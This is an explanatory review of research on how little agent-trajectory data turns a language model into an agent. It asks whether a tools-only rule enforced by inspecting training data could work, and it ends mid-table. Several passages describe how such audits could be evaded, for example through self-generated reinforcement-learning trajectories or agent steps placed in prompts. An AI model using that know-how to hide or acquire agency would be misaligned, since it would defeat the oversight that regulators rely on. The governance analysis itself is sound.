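# How little agent-trajectory data is enough to give a model agentic skill

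## What would a tools-only rule forbid, and why does the amount of agent data matter?

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps. It chooses an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, without a person directing each step. An AI tool answers a question or runs a computation on request and then stops. Some researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI want developers to build tools instead of agents, or at least to avoid building agents that are both general and highly capable. A tools-only rule would let developers train tools but forbid them to train autonomous general agents.

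One way to check whether a developer has kept to a tools-only rule is to inspect its training data. Developers commonly teach a model to act by training it on recordings of agents at work, called agent trajectories, and an inspector could search for those. Whether the search can work depends on how many trajectories a model needs before it has any agentic skill (the ability to finish multi-step tasks without step-by-step direction). Millions of trajectories would cost money, fill disks and leave a trail in the developer's records, but eighty would fit in an email attachment and be easy to miss. If a model can act tolerably well without any, finding none in its training data is very weak evidence that the developer has kept the rule.

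### What the proposals ask for

The distinction between tools and agents goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It reviewed a small charity that wanted to make a future superintelligent agent safe. Karnofsky thought the charity had overlooked an easier option, which was to build a tool that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides. In his description, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing data set. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent executes the action. On this picture, the two differ only in a few lines of code at the end, which a programmer can leave out.

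Karnofsky did not propose banning agents, though he favoured security measures to stop people launching unsafe ones. In his scheme, the data set is the information the program consults, and it is the same for the tool and the agent, so an inspector could not tell from it which one the programmer had built.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools will not stay tools. Part of the argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast, so competitors will remove the human. Branwen also argues that agents should learn better than tools because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. A short proof adds that an agent can do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to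 act, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. A ban is still possible, but developers would have a lasting reason to get round it.

The essay notes in an aside that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well, and Branwen counts that as a form of learning by imitation. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever the engineers wanted. If that is right, agentic skill has sources that an auditor searching for trajectories would miss.

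In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to design an AI that would remain a tool. They break agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argue that dangerous agency needs all three. Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence. One component generates theories to explain observations, and another returns the probability of an answer to a question. The system learns from a static dataset, with no feedback from the outside world.

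The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan and bans nothing, though its authors say that technical measures will also need legislation and treaties. They argue that a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no goals, but that a program can write a goal into the model's input at every turn and act on the output, which is roughly what a person with that goal would have written. They acknowledge that someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

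*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a rule about training data. It requires a developer to "contextualize" the data before training. The developer enters direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a certain person made a certain claim on a certain date. The model then learns to assign probabilities to statements. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, the model receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. Training must also never reward the model for what happens after it issues a prediction, which excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes.

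Neither requirement seems to keep agent trajectories out. A recording of an agent repairing software could presumably enter the dataset as an observation that a system took those steps, and it would be useful for training a model to forecast agents' behaviour. The deciding factors are how the developer labels the record and what the training rewards. Any agency the system needs goes into separate code that people can audit, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system.

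In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments use the law to shut off systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to steer developers towards "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties. The firmest limits would cap computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it. Below those caps, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and need regulators' approval before training.

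A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is "passive". To qualify, the system must have very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without a person directly involved and in control, even after "modest modification". If a hundred trajectories and an afternoon of fine-tuning would turn a model into a working agent, it is hard to call that model passive, even if it could not act on its own when released. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also describes "attested training", in which a training run produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. An audit of agent data would need something similar, because otherwise the inspector sees only what the developer hands over.

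Prominent proposals from 2026 would restrict capability or computing power. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any that people could easily modify to do so. Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced the bill as forthcoming legislation in September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill's summary does not mention training data, and the bill would not confine developers to tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would have states limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

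A tools-only rule that inspectors enforce by reading training sets is therefore assembled from Karnofsky's line between tools and agents, Aguirre's worry about modification, and some form of attestation. Inspectors can count data before anyone runs the model, but data are a proxy for skill, and perhaps a poor one. The amount still matters to a regulator who never opens a dataset, because Aguirre's test of passivity and the "easily modified" clause in the bill from Sanders and Casar both depend on how little it takes to change a model. The number of trajectories needed to turn a model into an agent is one measure of that.

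### What a trajectory contains, and where it enters training

Suppose a model is asked to find out why a shop's invoices are all dated one day early, and to fix the problem. The model writes that the cause is probably a time-zone conversion. It then makes a tool call, a command that searches the code for the function that formats dates, and gets back the names of two files. It opens one, changes a line and runs the shop's tests. One test fails because invoices issued at midnight are now dated a day late. The model writes that it has applied the conversion twice, deletes the duplicate and reruns the tests, which pass. The complete record of the task, reasoning, tool calls, results and correction is one agent trajectory. An ordinary training example on the same subject might ask how to convert time zones in Python and give the answer, without a failed test or a recovery from one.

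Developers train a model in stages and can include agent trajectories in almost any of them. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Many developers then add mid-training, a stage that uses billions of tokens to prepare the model for particular skills such as mathematics, programming or tool use. It works much like pretraining, but on a narrower range of material.

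In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce example outputs, which are good answers for a chatbot and the actions in trajectories for an agent. An agent usually isn't trained to reproduce the results that the environment returned, such as test output, because it doesn't need to learn to write them.

Agentic reinforcement learning needs no recorded trajectories to start. The model attempts tasks in an environment, a checker rewards success, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model produces its own trajectories in the process, often in large numbers. A developer could therefore train an agent and truthfully say that it had collected no agent data, so an audit would also have to cover the trajectories generated during training.

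A scaffold is the program around the model, and it involves no training. It gives the model the task and the available tools, carries out whatever tool call the model writes, adds the result to the input and prompts the model for the next step. A simple scaffold takes about a hundred lines of code. The same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent in a scaffold. This is roughly Karnofsky's picture, except that how well the agent works now depends heavily on what the model has learned.

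### Enough for what, and counted how?

A dataset can be enough to raise a model's score noticeably, or enough to bring the model up to a given level of skill. A regulator has to care about the level reached, although research teams mostly want to know about the gain. Suppose regulators set the capability line, the level of agentic skill above which the rule forbids a model, at 50 per cent on some test. Two models each gain ten points from the same hundred trajectories, one rising from 3 per cent to 13 and the other from 45 to 55. Only the second crosses the line, and it was already close. Whether the same gain takes a model over the line therefore depends on its zero-trajectory score, meaning what it scores when its declared training contained no agent trajectories.

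Researchers report the amount of agent data in trajectories, in tokens or as a mixture share, which is the percentage of a training stage's tokens or examples that consists of agent trajectories. A hundred trajectories of 40,000 tokens each, a plausible length for a programming task, contain 4 million tokens. If a developer fine-tunes on nothing else, the mixture share is 100 per cent. If the developer adds 100,000 question-and-answer examples of 500 tokens each, the trajectories make up 0.1 per cent of the examples but about 7 per cent of the tokens. In a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same hundred trajectories would make up 0.00004 per cent of the tokens.

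Differences in how teams count agent data widen the spread. Some teams split a forty-step episode into forty training examples, one for each action. Some count every token in the record, while others count only the tokens that the model learns to produce. File contents and command output can take up most of a programming trajectory, so one total may be several times the other. A limit of "one per cent agent data" would mean almost nothing until its drafters specified what the percentage was measured against and at which stage. The same is true of any detection threshold, the smallest amount that an audit can reliably find.

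### The tests

Most of the evidence on agentic skill comes as scores on a handful of benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub and runs tests on its fixes.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs that the model must complete by typing commands into a computer's terminal.
- tau2-bench casts the model as a customer-service agent that must follow company policy while it deals with a simulated customer.
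- AppWorld asks for everyday errands across simulated apps, such as shopping and payments, which the model operates by writing code.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in its inputs correctly, and newer versions add tasks of several turns.
- AgencyBench sets long software and research assignments with a series of connected requirements.

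A score on any of these benchmarks depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a fair comparison of two datasets uses the same scaffold for both. BFCL scores should be read with some caution, because a model can do well on much of the benchmark by writing single correct function calls, which requires far less than agentic skill.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the strongest models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark is still useful for comparing training recipes. When a team trains the same base model on two different datasets and tests both versions in the same scaffold, faulty tests and problems leaked in pretraining affect both about equally, so the difference between their scores is informative even where both scores are too high.

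## How well do models act as agents with no agent training at all?

Before developers had agent trajectories to train on, they got models to act by prompting alone. ReAct, a method from 2022, has the model write its reasoning and then an action, and shows it the environment's response before it writes more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reviews ReAct and two scaffolds from 2023, Reflexion and Voyager. In Reflexion, the model writes notes on what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads them before the next one. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, stores programs that worked and retrieves them for later tasks. Prompts still matter for much stronger models. When Rodionov changed one instruction in a prompt so that the agent would stop and report difficulties, its average score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points.

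These early scaffolds showed that a prompt can get a language model to act, but they are poor evidence of how well a model acts without training on agent trajectories. Voyager, for example, ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training data, so we can't tell whether it included agent trajectories.

A base model would make a cleaner test, but base models work badly in ordinary scaffolds. These scaffolds use a system prompt, a chat format and strict rules for writing tool calls, and a base model has had little or no practice with any of them. A low score might then mean only that the model got the format wrong. Fine-tuning the model first would solve this, but it would also change the model being tested. In October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a way around the problem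 in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They run base models as agents on full tasks without changing their weights.

### Getting a base model to continue an agent's log

Their method, ASAP, relies on the ability of every base model to continue a document, in this case the log of an agent at work. The model writes free-form text under a heading for its thinking, then a command between two tags. The scaffold stops it there, runs the command, pastes the output into the log between another pair of tags and lets the model continue. Base models are trained on plenty of similar text from software documentation and terminal logs. The format matters a great deal. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base model Qwen3.5-35B solved 33 per cent in this format, but 4 per cent when the whole exchange had to be in JSON, a rigid data format.

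The log also needs a beginning, because a base model has not been trained to start work from a task description alone. For each task, Qin and colleagues start the log with the first three steps of an attempt at the same task by an instruction-following model (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). These steps typically show the project's layout and open a few files that might be relevant. The team checked that the steps did not reveal the fix, and stopped at three because longer openings had begun to include parts of it.

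Some base models submit their work before editing anything, and some keep repeating the same command. The first time either happens, the scaffold blocks the action and adds a short hint to edit at least one source file or to try a different approach. If the model does it again, the attempt ends. Attempts are also limited to 30 steps.

### The scores of six open base models

Qin and colleagues tested six open-weight base models, running each one eight times on every task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus, which sets research questions that take repeated searching to answer. Each model attempted SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of tasks the model solved on a single attempt, averaged over the runs, and the second is the percentage it solved at least once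 in eight attempts.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified (SWE-agent) | SWE-bench Verified (OpenHands) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
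| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |

Every model scores above zero on every benchmark. The best models fix nearly two in five real software issues on the first try, before any conversational training. Leaked problems may have raised the SWE-bench Verified scores, but even the weakest model solves about one in eight tasks on the other two benchmarks. Looking up answers online explains almost none of the success, since Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found 17 in which the model seemed to be looking for the published solution.

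Qwen3.5-35B scores 34 per cent as a base model and 49 per cent after its full training, while MiMo-V2.5 goes from 38 to 74 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the fully trained models ran in the standard SWE-agent scaffold without ASAP's changes. Much of the difference is in persistence. When a test fails, the Qwen base model follows up with a valid new edit 32 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the fully trained model. The fully trained model is also more than twice as likely to submit its work explicitly instead of running out of steps or getting stuck.

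The weakest models gain the most, proportionally, from having eight attempts instead of one. In SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solves 7 per cent of the 500 issues on one attempt and 24 per cent at least once in eight. It solves none of them all eight times, whereas MiMo-V2.5 solves 82 that consistently. Repeated attempts are only useful if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is often easy in software because the project has tests.

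These results make it hard to set a score above which a model counts as capable. If the threshold were 20 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B would be well below it with one attempt. With eight attempts, it would be above the threshold in SWE-agent but below it in OpenHands. Changing only the scaffold changes Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points.

### What "base model" now leaves out

The six scores in the table may not all be zero-trajectory scores. Qin and colleagues do not say which of the models had seen agent trajectories, and a "base" model can no longer be assumed to have seen none.

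Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and cite the company's own corpus as an example. The trajectories come later, in mid-training, which the paper describes as a stage of hundreds of billions of tokens in leading coding models. For *IQuest-Q1* (2026), the developers generated more than a million task instances, ran an agent on each and kept the valid, complete trajectories for mid-training. A released "base model" may be a checkpoint from before or after mid-training.

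Of the six models, GLM-4.5 has the most clearly documented training on agent data. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a last stage of mid-training that lengthened the model's context and added "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories". They did the same for its successor and raised the share of trajectories in the later stages (*GLM-5*, 2026). If the released GLM-4.5 base model comes from the end of mid-training, it had been trained on a great many trajectories before Qin and colleagues tested it. This also matters for LIMI, a well-known experiment that trained GLM-4.5 on fewer than a hundred trajectories. Still, the GLM-4.5 base model does worse on SWE-bench Verified than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so a score doesn't show how many trajectories a model was trained on.

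It is less clear whether Qwen3.5's base models had any agent training. The pretraining section of the launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, mentions extra science and reasoning data but no trajectories. Qwen, the team that builds the models, describes the 9B base model as "pre-trained only" on its model card, but the same card lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The team also trained the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. A user on the model's public forum asked Qwen whether the checkpoint had received any tool-use or agent training, and no reply appears there. Qwen does give other models such training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training a coding model towards "agent-style interaction patterns".

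*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) offers circumstantial evidence that a Qwen base model had already seen agent trajectories. Engineers at Yandex gave the same agent fine-tuning to the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and to an early checkpoint of their own base model, which had been trained on reasoning data but not on tool use. Their checkpoint did much worse on most agent benchmarks. After they added agent trajectories to its pretraining, the gap narrowed substantially, and their model matched or beat Qwen's on some tasks. Trajectories in Qwen's training data would explain these results, but so would Qwen's model being better overall.

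Yandex at least describes its model's agent data, which included 7 billion tokens of trajectories from simulated business software, about a billion tokens of web searches, and trajectories the model had produced during earlier reinforcement learning. The company released only the checkpoint from after its reasoning and agent stage, so anyone outside Yandex who runs this "base model" as an agent is testing a model already trained on billions of tokens of agent data.

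A developer who tried to leave out all agent trajectories would probably still train on some. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gathered recordings of terminal sessions and logs of agents' tool calls from public sources, and a broad web crawl is likely to pick up some of the same material. A recording of a person at a terminal looks much like an agent trajectory, since each command responds to the output of the last, so a rule for excluding trajectories would have to specify whether it counted. The web pages, PDFs and code that *MidTool* (2026) draws on are less similar to trajectories, because they show how people use a tool without recording an actual session.

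The scores in the table are therefore best read as a measure of how well released models perform off the shelf. They are useful for a test like Aguirre's, which measures how far a released model is from being an agent, but much less useful for working out what the trajectories contributed.

### One model before and after its first trajectories

The best evidence on how models act without agent training comes from a model that Qin and colleagues trained themselves, so they knew what data went into it and when. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Stage 1 was general pretraining. Stage 2 used higher-quality text, including questions with answers and examples of following instructions, but no agent trajectories. The team introduced trajectories in stage 3 and kept using them until training ended. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent with one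 attempt per task.

| Checkpoint | Context length in training | Agent trajectories so far | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8K tokens | None | 10.15% |
| End of stage 3 | 32K tokens | Yes | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | 128K tokens | Yes | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | 256K tokens | Yes | 30.65% |

The 10.15 per cent is as close to a true zero-trajectory score as anyone has published for a current model of this kind. A fairly small model, whose developers knew they had given it no agent data, could repair about one real software issue in ten. Its agent score was still rising without any trajectories, by 2.2 points over the last third of stage 1, while the team's average on conventional benchmarks rose by only a quarter of a point. A larger model, or one with more pretraining, would probably score higher before any agent training.

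Judging by the logs of these attempts, the model had learned the format by the end of stage 2 but still struggled to produce usable patches, meaning sets of code changes that fitted the project's code. The scaffold could parse 99 per cent of its turns, up from 89 per cent after stage 1, and 97 per cent of its tool calls were valid, up from 80 per cent. Ordinary questions and instructions had apparently been enough to teach the format. But only 36 per cent of attempts produced a usable patch. After stage 3, 64 per cent did, and the share of usable patches that fixed the issue rose from about 28 per cent to 43 per cent. The model also ran tests in two-thirds of its attempts and got caught in loops much less often.

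The trajectories may not account for all of this improvement, because stage 3 also quadrupled the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once. An agent that opens a few source files soon uses up the earlier limit of 8,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues extended the stage 2 model's context with a technique called YaRN so that it could attempt the tasks, but a model may well work less reliably at an extended context length than at one it was trained on. They acknowledge that stage 3 introduced the trajectories and the longer context together.

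Later stages lengthened the context much further but gained little, 2.65 points in stage 4 and 0.7 in stage 5. This is only weak evidence against context as the explanation, because many attempts that overflow 8,000 tokens may fit into 32,000. *TrajLong* (2026) gives a reason to take context seriously. It turned agent trajectories into reading exercises on long texts, such as finding a piece of evidence or tracking a changing state. Models of 14 and 30 billion parameters then did better as agents in search, tool use and coding. Practice with long texts therefore seems to help, though these texts were made from trajectories.

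Other comparisons favour the trajectories. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compared versions of its model with and without agent mid-training after further training, and the versions with it did better on most agent benchmarks. Singhal and colleagues ran the same mid-training with and without trajectories, and credit the trajectories with most of the gain. Trajectories probably account for most of the 17-point jump in stage 3, but measuring their share would require repeating the stage with the long context and without the trajectories. If context accounts for some of the jump, 10 per cent is too low as a zero-trajectory score, because the model would have scored higher with the longer context alone.

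The borrowed opening steps have the opposite effect and raise the scores. They come from a capable model's attempt at the same task, so they demonstrate the format and may also point the base model towards the right files. Qin and colleagues measured their effect on 100 tasks. Without them, Qwen3.5-35B fell from 33 per cent to 24 and MiMo-V2.5 from 42 to 28, a loss of between a quarter and a third. The staged model would drop from 10 per cent to about 7 if it lost the same proportion, but it is weaker than those two and could easily depend on the opening more. The choice of opening seems to matter less, because switching to a set from a different model changed the two models' scores by at most 3 points. The openings also cannot easily explain the jump in stage 3, since every checkpoint started from the same ones.

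Three steps from another agent's attempt are, strictly speaking, a small piece of agent trajectory. But they are in the prompt rather than the training data, so an inspector who read every file the developer trained on would not find them. Anyone who has the model can add them to the prompt later.

A regulator may care more about how a base model responds to light fine-tuning than about how it performs without any. Qin and colleagues gave four of the six open models the same fine-tuning on 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent again. Qwen3-30B rose from 7 per cent to 20 and Gemma 4 from 7 to 19, which left both below Qwen3.5-9B's starting score. The two Qwen3.5 models, which had started at 22 and 34 per cent, gained about 3 points each, and the order of the four models did not change. Four models is a small sample, and the team does not say how many of the examples were agent trajectories,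 but the pattern would make sense if the Qwen3.5 models had already learned most of what this fine-tuning could teach.

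## Can fewer than a hundred trajectories make an agent?

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues made the boldest claim about small agent datasets in *LIMI* (September 2025). They fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories, and its AgencyBench score rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8 per cent. They concluded that a model becomes autonomous through carefully chosen demonstrations rather than large numbers of them.

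The 78 trajectories average 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million tokens, or roughly 13 megabytes of plain text. GLM-4.5 was already an agent before the team trained it, and most of the improvement appears only on the team's own test, so the result does not show that this little data can turn any capable model into an agent.

### The idea that fine-tuning brings out what is already there

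The argument comes from an earlier experiment on chatbots. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took most of these from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. In 43 per cent of comparisons, people rated the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's.

Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. Pengfei Liu, the second author of *LIMA*, is also the corresponding author of *LIMI*.

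*LIMA* also tested conversation, which, like an agent's work, extends over several turns. None of the 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the user's instructions within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45 to 76 per cent and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing, so the researchers inferred that it had learned most of this skill in pretraining.

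Later work has challenged the hypothesis, partly over how to measure success. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the *LIMA* examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. The *LIMA*-style model got many maths questions wrong, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of the maths-trained model. A model can therefore win a preference vote with well-formatted answers even when it lacks the skill. This mistake is less likely with tests that check whether a program runs or a booking went through.

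A more precise version of the hypothesis has held up better. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use the model, so a short program is enough if the model already has the skill. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, pretrained models could reach high scores, but often only with programs megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training (everything that follows pretraining and mid-training), programs of less than a kilobyte were enough. The paper did not test agent tasks, but if they follow the same pattern, a small dataset should help a post-trained model far more than it helps a base model.

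Post-training still changes more than a model's style. *Represented but misread* (2026), a November study that intervened in models' internal processing at different stages of training, found that post-training altered weights in the early layers and changed how the processing of a question draws on the text it refers to, which changed the substance of the models' judgments. The study concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole. It also cites earlier evidence that the gains from post-training keep growing with more data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is only learning a format.

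### How the team made 78 trajectories

Xiao and colleagues wanted to know whether the *LIMA* result would hold for agents. They gathered 78 tasks from two kinds of work, software development with a human partner and scientific research. Sixty came from the daily work of professional developers and researchers. For the other 18, GPT-5 wrote several thousand tasks based on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) in 100 popular GitHub repositories, and the team picked the ones that best suited the two kinds of work.

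Four PhD students then worked through the tasks with GPT-5 in SII CLI, a scaffold with tools for programming and research. They repeated each task until an attempt succeeded and kept its full record, including GPT-5's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and the students' feedback. The longest record is 152,000 tokens. The count of 78 leaves out the failed attempts and the thousands of tasks that the team passed over, none of which are in the training set. Because a student took part in every trajectory, the model trained on these records was learning to work with a person who gives feedback as well as to work alone.

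The team trained two models on the resulting dataset, GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion). For comparison, they also trained GLM-4.5 on three existing agent datasets with the same settings. The AgencyBench score averages three figures: the share of requirements the model meets on its first turn, the share of tasks it completes within three rounds of feedback, and a measure of how many rounds it has left over. The team also ran the models on outside benchmarks, which gave seven scores. The last column of the table is the plain mean of those seven, calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

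| Model and added training data | Examples | AgencyBench | Mean of seven outside scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | None | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| GLM-4.5 with the LIMI trajectories | 78 | 73.5 | 45.6 |
| GLM-4.5 with CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 | 43.5 |
| GLM-4.5 with AFM web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-4.5 with AFM code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 | 38.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 17.0 | 40.2 |
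| GLM-4.5-Air with the LIMI trajectories | 78 | 34.3 | 41.0 |

### Checking the result against its own tables

The paper's abstract reports that LIMI improved on models trained on 10,000 samples by 53.7 per cent, but its results section calls this 53.7 percentage points. The scores were 73.5 and 47.8, so the gain was 25.7 points, or about 54 per cent in relative terms. The larger dataset was also a weak baseline. It raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench by less than 3 points and lowered its mean score on the outside benchmarks by 4. The other two datasets lowered the model's AgencyBench score. The comparison therefore shows that these three datasets were a poor fit for this model and test, not that 78 good trajectories match 10,000 good ones.

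AgencyBench had only ten tasks at the time, each with several subtasks, so a rise of 28 points equals about three tasks. All fifteen people credited with the benchmark also co-wrote *LIMI*. The test ran in SII CLI, where the students and GPT-5 had produced the training data.

The AgencyBench tasks are also closely related to the training data. Xiao and colleagues derived many of their research tasks from academic papers, and the papers they cite for this are their own. One is about how well language models follow people's changing mental states, and the fifth AgencyBench task compares models on DynToM, the dataset from that paper. Another is about searching for datasets, and the seventh task asks the agent to find datasets on the Hugging Face website. The figure that illustrates a typical query shows the third AgencyBench task, programming the board game Gomoku. This doesn't prove that the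 team trained on its test, but they don't mention any check for overlap in their account of the dataset.

On the outside benchmarks, the gain shrinks to 3.4 points. This figure slightly understates LIMI's gain in agentic skill, because only two of the seven scores, from the airline and retail versions of tau2-bench, come from multi-turn agent tasks. The others mostly measure how well a model writes code. The average gain on the two tau2-bench scores was 7.4 points, which is respectable for 78 trajectories about other subjects.

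Most of the gain on the outside benchmarks, however, depends on the scaffold. The team ran these benchmarks again without SII CLI, and GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7 and LIMI 49.7, a gain of 1.1 points before rounding. The two tau2-bench scores rose by 2.3 points on average, although the retail score fell from 52.6 to 49.1. GLM-4.5 evidently worked poorly with SII CLI, averaging 6.5 points lower on the seven scores with it than without it. After training, the difference was 4.2 points. About two-thirds of the outside gain therefore comes from the model getting used to an unfamiliar scaffold.

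Across the seven scores reported both with and without the SII CLI scaffold, LIMI averages 4.2 points worse with it. The paper concludes the opposite. It reports an average of 57.2 with the scaffold and 50.0 without, and credits the scaffold with the 7.2-point difference, but only the average with the scaffold includes the three AgencyBench figures.

LIMI's printed average of 57.2 also doesn't match its component scores. The mean of its seven outside scores and three AgencyBench figures is 54.0. The same calculation reproduces the printed average for all six other GLM models in the table, so the 57.2 is probably a slip.

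The starting model's developers had already trained it on agent trajectories, according to *GLM-4.5*, and Xiao and colleagues credit it with a 90.6 per cent success rate at calling tools. The smaller model was trained on the same 78 trajectories, and its AgencyBench score doubled to 34.3, but that was still well below the 45.1 that GLM-4.5 had scored before training on any of them.

### What has happened since

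No independent team appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The closest work is *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a follow-up that collected part of its data in SII CLI. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6, the next model in the series, on 239 trajectories and reports a relative gain of 47 per cent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. These trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, and are twice as long as LIMI's. They total about 20 million tokens, six times as many as in LIMI.

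The more interesting difference is that GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories itself. It worked through chains of related pull requests, a second copy of the model compared its changes with the human developers' changes, and the team kept only the attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Some information came from outside, since the second copy had the correct answer and could send the first one back to try again up to three times. Otherwise GLM-4.6 learned from its own best attempts rather than from a stronger model. The paper describes the result as unlocking an "intrinsic" potential.

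AgencyBench has also grown to 138 tasks (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *AgencyBench*). This version would be a much better test of LIMI, but the paper's main results cover nine other models. Li, Shi and colleagues also report that models tend to perform best in the scaffold their developers built or tuned for them, which they call a "home-field advantage". LIMI had the same kind of advantage in 2025.

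### Three other small datasets

Other teams have trained agents on a few hundred trajectories, usually starting from models with much less agent training than GLM-4.5. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) used trajectories from GPT-4 to teach models to answer questions with a Google search tool, and tested them on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a set of 2,438 real programming tasks and collected successful attempts, averaging 19,000 tokens each, by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) recorded two people doing everyday jobs on Windows computers for a day, and tested their model, PC Agent-E, on 141 similar tasks in WindowsAgentArena-V2. Scores in the table are percentages.

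| Experiment | Starting model | Trajectories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
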